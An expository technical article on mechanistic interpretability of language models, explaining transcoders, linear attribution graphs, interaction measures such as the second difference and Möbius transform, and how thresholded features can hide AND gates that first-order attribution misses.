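# Conjunctive computation in language models and the interaction effects that first-order attribution misses

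## Features, transcoders and linear attribution graphs

Conjunctive computation is computation whose outcome needs two or more inputs present together, as an AND gate does. Language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues, may do a good deal of it, and the usual methods for explaining them can miss it. Those methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a network's internal steps in terms people can follow. Many of them use first-order attribution, which gives each input one score for its part in a result and gives combinations no score. This might not be enough, because when an outcome needs two inputs together, neither input has a separate share to measure. A step that needs both inputs can get the same pair of scores as a step that only adds them.

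A widely used first-order method for language models produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes represent things active inside the model on that prompt, and its edges are linear contributions from one node to another.

### Attention layers and MLP layers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions within one layer, at one token position, as

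x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream is a running total to which the attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) steps add their outputs. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, that determines how much the current position takes from itself and from each earlier position. The head then applies a linear transformation to what it took and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by the result. Before each attention and MLP step, the model normalises the stream, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size.

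Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is exactly the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. Linear attribution relies on this. The attention weights, the normalisation and the neurons are not linear, so an attribution graph needs a way to work around each of them.

### Features and sparse dictionaries

Neurons look like the natural units for a description of the MLP. Unfortunately most of them are active for several unrelated concepts, and they are seldom at zero, so it is hard to tell when one is "on". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on an open-source library for attribution graphs, give the common explanation that models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. The common remedy is a sparse dictionary, a small auxiliary network that re-expresses a dense vector h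 as a much longer vector z with few nonzero entries:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function that keeps the entries of z from going negative, and h′ is the vector that the dictionary is trained to reconstruct. The vector z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h. Each entry is a feature, and its value on a given token is the feature's activation. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training usually penalises both poor reconstruction and feature activity, so nearly all activations are zero on any one token.

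Many features match a recognisable concept. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature from the small model GPT-2 and computed which tokens raise it most through their embeddings. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. The researchers also examined 50 random features from each of two kinds of dictionary, without knowing which kind each feature came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of one kind and 38 of the other. But the match between features and concepts is loose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the form of attribution graph described here, uses twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve. One concept is often spread over several narrower features, which researchers then group by hand into "supernodes".

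Dictionaries may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of one common kind of dictionary, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard subject-verb agreement test. Most work on attribution graphs still uses dictionaries.

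### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that reconstructs its input vector. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and reconstructs that layer's output, so it imitates the layer's computation rather than describing a state as an SAE does.

The difference matters as soon as one asks how an earlier feature affects a later one. With an SAE before the MLP and another after it, the effect runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its size per unit of activation changes from input to input. With transcoders the neurons drop out of the path. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

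(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product on the right depends only on trained weights and is the same for every text. Only the activation varies.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the encoder equation is

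a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′ over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the feature's pre-activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which documents the company's training set-up for dictionaries, has a bias term inside the brackets as well.

JumpReLU is the function that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to sparse autoencoders. It is defined for a pre-activation z and a positive threshold θ, and training finds a separate θ for each feature:

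JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A feature with a threshold of 4 therefore has an activation of 0 at a pre-activation of 3.9, and an activation of 4.1 at a pre-activation of 4.1. The older ReLU function sets only negative pre-activations to zero, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy case to explain why that is worse. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but often still positive when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also shrink every correct activation by the same amount. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the correct activations.

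The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained one with about a million features on the open model Llama-3.2-1B, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. The cross-layer design gives shorter explanations. For a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put all of that into features at the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the per-layer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model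 really works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

### The local replacement model

Putting the transcoder's output in place of every MLP gives a replacement model, and it is a fairly rough copy. The largest one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (The set left out easy cases: it contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) Errors at one layer also feed into the next. For the study of a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which differs from the original in these respects:

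- At each layer and position, the transcoder's output plus an error term replaces the MLP's output. The error term is the difference between the true output and the reconstruction on this prompt, held constant.
- The attention patterns keep the values they had on this prompt.
- The denominators of the normalisation steps keep their values too.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly on the chosen prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The construction leaves only the nonlinearities that turn each feature's pre-activation into its activation.

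Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the attention weights took the values they did or any interactions that produced those values. Some newer graphs, such as those that the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers for the model Qwen3-1.7B, include nodes for attention.

### Edges and what they sum to

The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

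A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. More exactly, w(s→t) is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation, with every nonlinearity held fixed, and it adds up all the linear routes from one to the other, whether these stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads. Token and error nodes have edges of the same kind, with the embedding or error vector taking the place of the activation and decoder vector. One backward pass through the model yields all the edges into one target.

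Because everything between source and target is linear, the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

When the dictionary and the model have bias terms, the sum differs from h_t by a constant. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to image generators, combines these terms into a single number for each target and leaves it out of the graph.

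An invented example shows what the sum does and does not settle. Suppose a target feature has four incoming edges and no bias.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Token embedding | – | – | 0.3 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.8 |
| Pre-activation | | | 4.5 |

If the target's threshold is 4, its activation is 4.5. If the threshold is 5, its activation is 0, although every contribution is the same. The edges fully explain the pre-activation, but not the activation. Mazur and colleagues decompose the pre-activation because it is additive in its sources, which makes the decomposition exact, and because it remains informative when a feature is off. However, later features receive only the activation, and the thresholding step that produces it can turn a sum of contributions into an AND gate that the edges don't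 show.

### Size and pruning

In Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries, an average of 88 features were active per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 active features and nearly two million pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, because the source must be in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position, but a short prompt can still have millions of edges.

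Pruning makes such a graph readable. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, then M² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, M³ those of all three-step paths, and the total over paths of every length is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. By default, the procedure keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish promoting effects from suppressing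 ones. Each node is also scored separately, so the ranking doesn't reflect the importance of two nodes that matter only in combination.

What survives can be quite easy to read. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph from the small open model Gemma-2 2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active first and then activate features that promote the answer "Austin", while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. They also stress that such a graph traces the model's computation on a single prompt, so one that shows how a model adds 57 and 39 cannot directly show how it adds numbers in general.

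### Ablation

A graph describes the local replacement model, so claims about the original model need to be tested on the original. The basic test is ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero and rerunning the model to see what changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models choose words in advance, describes the usual method. If z is the vector of feature activations and z′ is the same vector with the chosen entry set to zero, the method adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output and then runs the rest of the model. Testing n features separately takes n runs.

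Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is decent support for the graphs. But they note that an ablation is almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention patterns are frozen, so the real test is whether the graphs predict effects two or more steps away. The evidence for these indirect effects is weaker. When they applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers.

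In the local replacement model, the direct effect of ablating a source is to lower the target's pre-activation by exactly the value of the edge between them. In the example above, with a threshold of 4, removing the token embedding lowers the pre-activation from 4.5 to 4.2, and the activation falls by the same 0.3. Removing feature 2 lowers the pre-activation by 2.0, to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 4.5, to zero.

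## What an interaction is: AND, OR, XOR, sums and products

In the example above, removing feature 1 alone also switches the target off, so feature 1 and feature 2 each have an ablation effect of 4.5. Removing both has an effect of 4.5 too, although the separate effects add up to 9. An interaction is this difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

### The second difference

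Let f be the output of some step in a network with two inputs, and write 1 for an input that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The second difference is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

It equals what input 1 adds when input 2 is present, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus what input 1 adds when input 2 is absent, f(1,0) − f(0,0). Exchanging the roles of the two inputs gives the same number. (For a smooth function and very small changes, it becomes a second derivative.)

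| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum, x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Product, x1 × x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A positive second difference means that the inputs' joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. OR has a negative second difference because its inputs are redundant, and XOR has a more negative one because each input reverses the effect of the other. Every weighted sum has a second difference of zero, whatever its weights and constant.

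Different gates can have the same second difference. "Not both" has the outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, and its second difference is −1, the same as for OR. Telling such gates apart requires all four outputs.

On 0/1 inputs a product is simply an AND. A neuron or a transcoder feature only adds its inputs, but the nonlinear function that follows is enough to make an AND:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

With neither input present the sum is −1, with one present it is 0, and with both it is 1, so the output is 1 only when both are present. This is an AND only because the inputs are 0 or 1. If each input has strength 2 when present, either one alone gives an output of 1, so a positive output no longer requires both. The two together give 3, and the second difference is still 1, but that is now only a third of the output.

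An OR gate can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 1 minus the gate above applied to 1 − x and 1 − y. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built this OR gate into a toy transformer and ran three automatic methods for finding the components behind a behaviour. None of them identified both of the gate's inputs.

### Groups of any size

For more than two inputs, let v(T) be the output when the inputs in the coalition T are present and all others are at their baseline. The interaction of a group S is

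I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a single input this is its effect on its own, and for a pair it is the second difference. Mathematicians call the formula the Möbius transform, and in game theory I(S) is the Harsanyi dividend. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe it as the irreducible effect of S, meaning what remains after one subtracts everything that smaller groups already explain.

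The terms add back up to the output exactly, for every coalition T:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ_{S⊆T, S≠∅} I(S)

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits John Harsanyi with proving in 1963 that the terms sum to the full output. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that covers every coalition T. They substitute the definition of I(S) into the sum and collect the copies of each v(L). Each v(L) appears once for every group S that contains L and lies within T, with a sign that alternates with the size of S. If T has k more members than L, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is 0 unless k is 0, so only v(T) remains.

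Two functions of three inputs show how the terms behave. A three-input AND is 1 only when all three are present, and a 2-of-3 threshold is 1 when at least two are.

| Group | Three-input AND | 2-of-3 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each single input | 0 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

For the threshold, the term for all three inputs is the full output, minus the outputs of the three pairs, plus those of the three single inputs, minus the output with nothing present: 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. Each of the three pairs has already contributed 1, so the −2 corrects the overcount and doesn't mean that the three inputs together suppress the output.

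Testing only pairs of inputs can miss a three-input AND. Any two of its inputs have a second difference of 0 when the third is absent and 1 when it is present. The result of a pairwise test therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the inputs outside the pair.

An OR of n inputs takes 2ⁿ − 1 nonzero AND terms. For three inputs, the single terms are 1, the pair terms are −1 and the triple term is 1. Qin and colleagues and Lou and colleagues therefore add OR interactions, which count when any member of their group is present. In a sentence calling the service terrible and the food awful, either adjective may be enough to signal a bad review. The researchers split the output v(T) into v(T)/2 + γ(T) for the AND terms and v(T)/2 − γ(T) for the OR terms, and choose γ(T) to minimize the sum of the terms' absolute values. The division between AND and OR therefore depends partly on a preference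 for short descriptions.

In current language models the inputs are usually words. Lou and colleagues chose ten words from each prompt and ran the model on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of masking them. Each prompt typically had 50 to 150 interactions large enough to matter. On one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" had an AND interaction of 0.87, which raised the score of "variation" as the next word. On another, "fly" and "airspace" had an OR interaction of −0.53, which lowered the score of "rules".

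The transform rewrites the 1,024 outputs of any function of ten binary inputs as 1,024 interaction terms, so the exact match between the terms and the model's outputs is not evidence that the model computes with those terms. However, a small share of the terms reproduces the outputs well, which the transform does not guarantee. Other scores can be computed from the terms. For example, the Shapley value divides each I(S) equally among the members of S, as *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains.

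### What counts as absent

All of these formulas need a state that counts as "absent", and the labels matter. An AND is on only if both inputs are present, which is to say that it goes off if either one is removed. Write r1 = 1 − x1 and r2 = 1 − x2 for the removals. Then

1 − x1x2 = r1 + r2 − r1r2

and the right-hand side is the OR of r1 and r2. The AND of two presences has become an OR of two removals, with the output also reversed. Qin and colleagues prove the general version: an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged and the sign flipped.

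This matters in practice because researchers run experiments in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal activations with those from a run on a different prompt. Noising puts corrupted activations into a normal run, and denoising puts normal activations into a corrupted run. Noising either input of an AND breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. For an OR, denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

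They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words promotes "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, which comes after the AND.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the contrast between noising and denoising to sort a circuit's connections into AND gates, OR gates and "adders". Such a comparison again computes a second difference. For input 1, the noising effect is f(1,1) − f(0,1) and the denoising effect is f(1,0) − f(0,0), so noising minus denoising is exactly the interaction. With more than two inputs, the same subtraction gives the sum of all the interactions that involve input 1, and those can cancel. In the 2-of-3 threshold, noising one input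 leaves the output unchanged because two remain, and denoising one leaves it unchanged because one isn't enough. Both effects are therefore 0 for every input, although each pair term is 1 and the triple term is −2.

The size of the baseline matters as well. If the inputs to a product are a and b, with baselines a₀ and b₀, the second difference is

(a − a₀)(b − b₀)

The interaction between the inputs depends on the baseline, even when the function is the same product. For inputs of 3 and 2 and a baseline of zero, the interaction is 6, the whole product. If the baseline is a mean of 2 for each input, the interaction is 0, and the single effect of input 1 accounts for the entire change from 4 to 6.

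*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same freedom exists in a formula that doesn't come from an experiment. The same function can be written as x1 + x2 + x1x2, which seems to contain two separate effects and an interaction, or as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which seems to be all interaction.

No baseline suits every purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning for most components, and they generally prefer values from a second, similar prompt. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each leads tests the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that respond to political leaders in general. Zero is easier to defend for sparse features, since nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Qin and colleagues mask words with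 a special token because zeros and averages can introduce artificial signals into the model.

The inputs outside the chosen set also affect f, so an interaction measured on one prompt may not be a good guide to the same interaction on another. Qin and colleagues asked a model which of several animals does not lay eggs, then changed only the formatting around the question, for instance "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer went from right to wrong. Even on questions where the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

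### The scale of the output

An output can be a probability p, a log-probability or a logit, and the choice among them can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign. The logit here is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which both Qin and colleagues and Lou and colleagues use. The word also refers to a language model's raw score for a token, before the model converts scores to probabilities.

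Suppose that two inputs each add 2 to the logit of some token, so that on the logit scale they do not interact at all. The other scales give different results, which also depend on the logit before either input is present:

| Starting logit | Probabilities with 0, 1 and 2 inputs | Interaction in logit | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
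| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

In the top row, the inputs look like a partial AND on the probability scale and a partial OR on the log-probability scale. In the bottom row, they also look like an OR on the probability scale, because one input alone brings the probability close to its maximum.

Statisticians know well that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials of two treatments at once, defines an interaction in three ways, as the second difference of response rates, as a ratio of risks and as a ratio of odds. The last two correspond to second differences of log-probabilities and logits. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that a change of scale can remove some interactions.

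One cannot always escape by finding a scale on which nothing interacts. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. The algebra is brief. With no interaction in probability, p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. With none in log-probability, p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Combining the two gives

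(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0

so at least one of the factors has no effect on its own.

Interactions in exact gates are less sensitive to the choice of scale. If an output is equally low in three of the four cases and high only when both inputs are present, any strictly increasing change of scale leaves the second difference positive. Any claim about a partial AND should specify the scale, and claims based on probabilities near 0 or 1 deserve particular suspicion.

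In an attribution graph, the corresponding choice is between measuring a target's pre-activation and measuring its activation. The edges into a target sum to its pre-activation, so two sources with direct edges into it have an interaction of exactly zero in the pre-activation, even if the target activates only when both sources are active.

### Averaging over the data

An interaction is a property of the function that combines the features. People sometimes call two features conjunctive because they tend to be active together, but that is a property of the texts. Features for Dallas and Texas may often occur together, yet they don't interact in a later feature that only adds them. The inputs to an AND do interact, even if they are statistically independent. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) makes the same point, that neither correlation nor interaction implies the other.

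The data do enter if one defines absence by an average instead of a fixed baseline. Lengerich and colleagues count as interaction only the variation in the output that no smaller set of inputs can explain, and this depends on how often each combination occurs. When all four combinations of two 0/1 inputs are equally common, their method gives

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25 X

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) + 0.25 X

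where X is a centred XOR, equal to 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. AND and OR have the same separate effects, and their interactions have the same size and opposite signs. When both inputs are present, the AND's output of 1 consists of four equal quarters: the average, one for each input and one for the interaction. With a baseline of zero the pair would get everything.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, work done mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extend the averaging approach to any function and to correlated inputs. For an input (x₀, y₀) drawn from data (X, Y), their interaction term, the generalised Wick product, is

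f(x₀,y₀) − E[f(x₀,Y)] − E[f(X,y₀)] + 2E_ind[f] − E_joint[f]

Here E is an average over the data. E_joint takes X and Y from the same example, and E_ind draws them separately, which breaks any correlation between them. In experiments, drawing them separately means resample ablation, which replaces an input with its value on a randomly chosen example.

In an accompanying post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris work through the case where f is a product. The effect of x₀, at the average y, is (x₀ − E[X]) E[Y], and likewise for y₀. What remains after the average and the two separate effects is

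(x₀ − E[X])(y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X,Y)

which measures how much more the two values go together than the data would lead one to expect. To put numbers in, let X average 2, Y average 3 and their covariance be 1, so that the average product is 7. The input (4, 5) has a product of 20. Of this, 7 is the average, 6 is the effect of x₀, 4 is the effect of y₀ and 3 is the interaction. A baseline of zero would assign all 20 to the interaction.

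For sparse features, the two approaches nearly agree. Suppose the inputs to an AND are independent and each is active on 1% of tokens. When both are active, the average accounts for 0.0001 of the output, each single effect for 0.0099, and the interaction for 0.9801. The equal quarters came from inputs that are active half the time, which is unusual for a dictionary feature.

MacLeod and colleagues also define an average version, the generalised covariance:

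K = E_joint[f] − E_ind[f]

K is the interaction term in the generalised cumulant decomposition, which splits up the function's average output, while the Wick version splits up its output on one example. For 0/1 inputs, K equals the second difference multiplied by the covariance of the inputs, so it is zero for a perfect AND whose inputs are independent. A K of zero means that the correlation between the inputs does not affect the average output, but the function need not be a sum.

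Their main warning is that people who measure only separate effects are assuming the interactions are 0. The assumption fails badly when inputs are redundant. If you replace one word of a long French sentence with an English one, a language classifier will still answer "French", so every word scores close to zero, though replacing all of them would change the answer. Components inside models can be redundant too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. They cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component appeared to have only about 30% of its real effect.

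The post also suggests ablating a set of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects. This check takes one extra run. If the two values differ, there is an interaction somewhere in the set, though the check does not show where. It detects the interaction in the 2-of-3 threshold, where the separate effects are all 0 and the joint effect is 1. If the values agree, there may be no interactions, or they may cancel. For example, suppose an output adds an AND of two inputs to an OR of two others, with all four present. Ablating the inputs one at a time gives effects of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and ablating all four together gives 2, so the check misses both gates.

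## How a thresholded feature hides an AND gate in an attribution graph

Suppose two earlier features each contribute 0.6 to a later feature's pre-activation, and nothing else contributes. The pre-activation is 1.2, and the attribution graph has two edges of 0.6. Whether the later feature is an AND gate or a plain sum depends on its threshold, which the graph doesn't contain.

| Threshold | Activation with neither input | With one input | With both inputs | Second difference |
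|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.0, removing either input reduces the feature's activation from 1.2 to 0. With a threshold of 0.1, removing one input reduces it only to 0.6, and this drop of 0.6 matches the attribution on that input's edge. The two graphs are identical because, when both inputs are present, the feature has an activation of 1.2 and passes on the same values under either threshold.

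The derivation of the edges removes the AND gate. Dunefsky and colleagues start from the full formula for a feature's activation, which applies ReLU to a weighted sum plus a bias. They set the bias aside because it is constant, and they ignore the ReLU because they assume that the feature is active. The remaining expression is linear, but whether the feature would stay active without one of its inputs depends on the bias and the ReLU.

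The error carries over to later steps. If the later feature has a weight of 2 into some output token's score, the path from each input has a strength of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, but removing one input of the AND gate lowers the score by 2.4.

### The margin test

Let c_i be the contribution of input i, b the feature's bias and θ its threshold. The pre-activation is

h = b + Σ c_i

and an active feature has a positive margin, m = h − θ. Setting input i to zero lowers the pre-activation to h − c_i. That switches the feature off if h − c_i ≤ θ, or equivalently if

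c_i ≥ m

So an input is individually necessary exactly when its contribution is at least the margin. Equality counts because JumpReLU outputs 0 at the threshold. Likewise, removing several inputs switches the feature off exactly when their contributions add up to at least the margin.

With the threshold of 1.0, the margin is 0.2, and each contribution of 0.6 exceeds it. With the threshold of 0.1, the margin is 1.1, which the two contributions exceed only together. This second feature is therefore active when either input is present, as in an OR gate, although its activation level is the sum of their contributions.

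The test uses zero as the baseline and assumes that the other inputs keep their values. If removing a source also changes other inputs to the same target, the test must use the total change instead of c_i. The result holds only for the prompt tested. With the same weights and threshold, if the first input were twice as active, it would contribute 1.2, enough to pass the threshold of 1.0 alone. The second input would then be unnecessary, and the target would no longer act as an AND gate.

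Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this switching matters in real dictionaries. Li zeroed one feature at a time in sparse autoencoders for the small Pythia models and recorded how the features one layer later changed. Most of these dictionaries use a TopK rule, which keeps the features with the highest pre-activations (16 out of 32,768 in one case) instead of giving each feature its own threshold. On five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared size of the change. The activation of a feature that switched typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its pre-activation, compared with 2 times in the AND gate above.

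These figures don't mean that most features are AND gates, because a single switch among the 16 active features counts as a change, and under TopK, when one feature drops out, another usually replaces it. The size of the effect also depends on how much a feature's activation jumps at the threshold. In a ReLU dictionary, where activations shrink smoothly to zero, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

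### Biases and suppressing inputs

A negative bias or a suppressing input raises the amount that the other inputs must supply. For the feature to be active, the positive contributions must add up to more than

R = θ − b + (total size of the negative contributions)

The feature that only adds has contributions of 0.6 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1. A third input that contributes −0.6 raises R from 0.1 to 0.7, so neither positive input is enough alone. The pre-activation is then 0.6 and the margin is 0.5, so both positive inputs pass the margin test. A bias of −0.6 would have the same effect. The graph shows an edge from the suppressing input but doesn't mark it as the reason for the gate, and it often omits the bias.

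In a ReLU transcoder like that of Dunefsky and colleagues, the bias alone sets the threshold. With a bias of −1.0, the two contributions of 0.6 give an activation of ReLU(1.2 − 1.0) = 0.2, so the edges sum to six times the activation. Like the JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0, this feature activates only when both inputs are present, but removing either one lowers the activation by only 0.2.

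A suppressing input can never be necessary, because its contribution is negative and the margin of an active feature is positive. If an error term's contribution reaches the margin, the gate has a necessary input that nobody can interpret.

### Pruning away a necessary input

Now let the two contributions be 0.9 and 0.2, with a threshold of 1.0. The pre-activation is 1.1 and the margin is 0.1, so the feature needs both inputs to activate. A pruning rule that keeps the largest edges until they cover 80% of the input will keep only the 0.9 edge, which makes up 82% of the total. The pruned graph then contains an active feature whose only remaining input is too weak to activate it.

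Standard pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output, so a weak but necessary input may survive because it matters elsewhere. Before pruning, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features. Any percentage cutoff below 100% can still remove a necessary input. For example, if two inputs contribute 0.99 and 0.015 to a feature with a threshold of 1.0, the larger one supplies 98.5% of the total, but both are needed to reach the threshold.

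A safer rule is to drop inputs only while the dropped contributions add up to less than the margin, so the remaining inputs still activate the feature. The drawback is that a feature with a small margin keeps nearly all of its edges.

### Gates in which no single input is necessary

Five inputs that each contribute 0.3 give a pre-activation of 1.5, which exceeds a threshold of 1.0 by a margin of 0.5. The feature stays active if any one input is removed but not if any two are, so it is a 4-of-5 gate. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on computation in neural networks, uses the term "threshold gate" for any function that is 1 when at least t of its r inputs are present. The gate is an AND when t equals r and an OR when t is 1. When all contributions equal c and there is no bias, t is the smallest whole number for which t × c exceeds the threshold. If each input here contributed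 0.35 instead, three would be enough.

Single ablations make this gate look like a plain sum. Removing any one input lowers the activation by 0.3, exactly the value of its edge. Removing all five lowers it by 1.5, the total of the five separate effects, so comparing the joint effect with that total doesn't show an interaction either. Only removing two, three or four inputs together reveals the gate. Removing two, for example, lowers the activation by 1.5, whereas a plain sum would fall by 0.6. The Möbius transform gives each group of four inputs an interaction of 1.2, the group of five an interaction of −4.5, and every smaller group zero.

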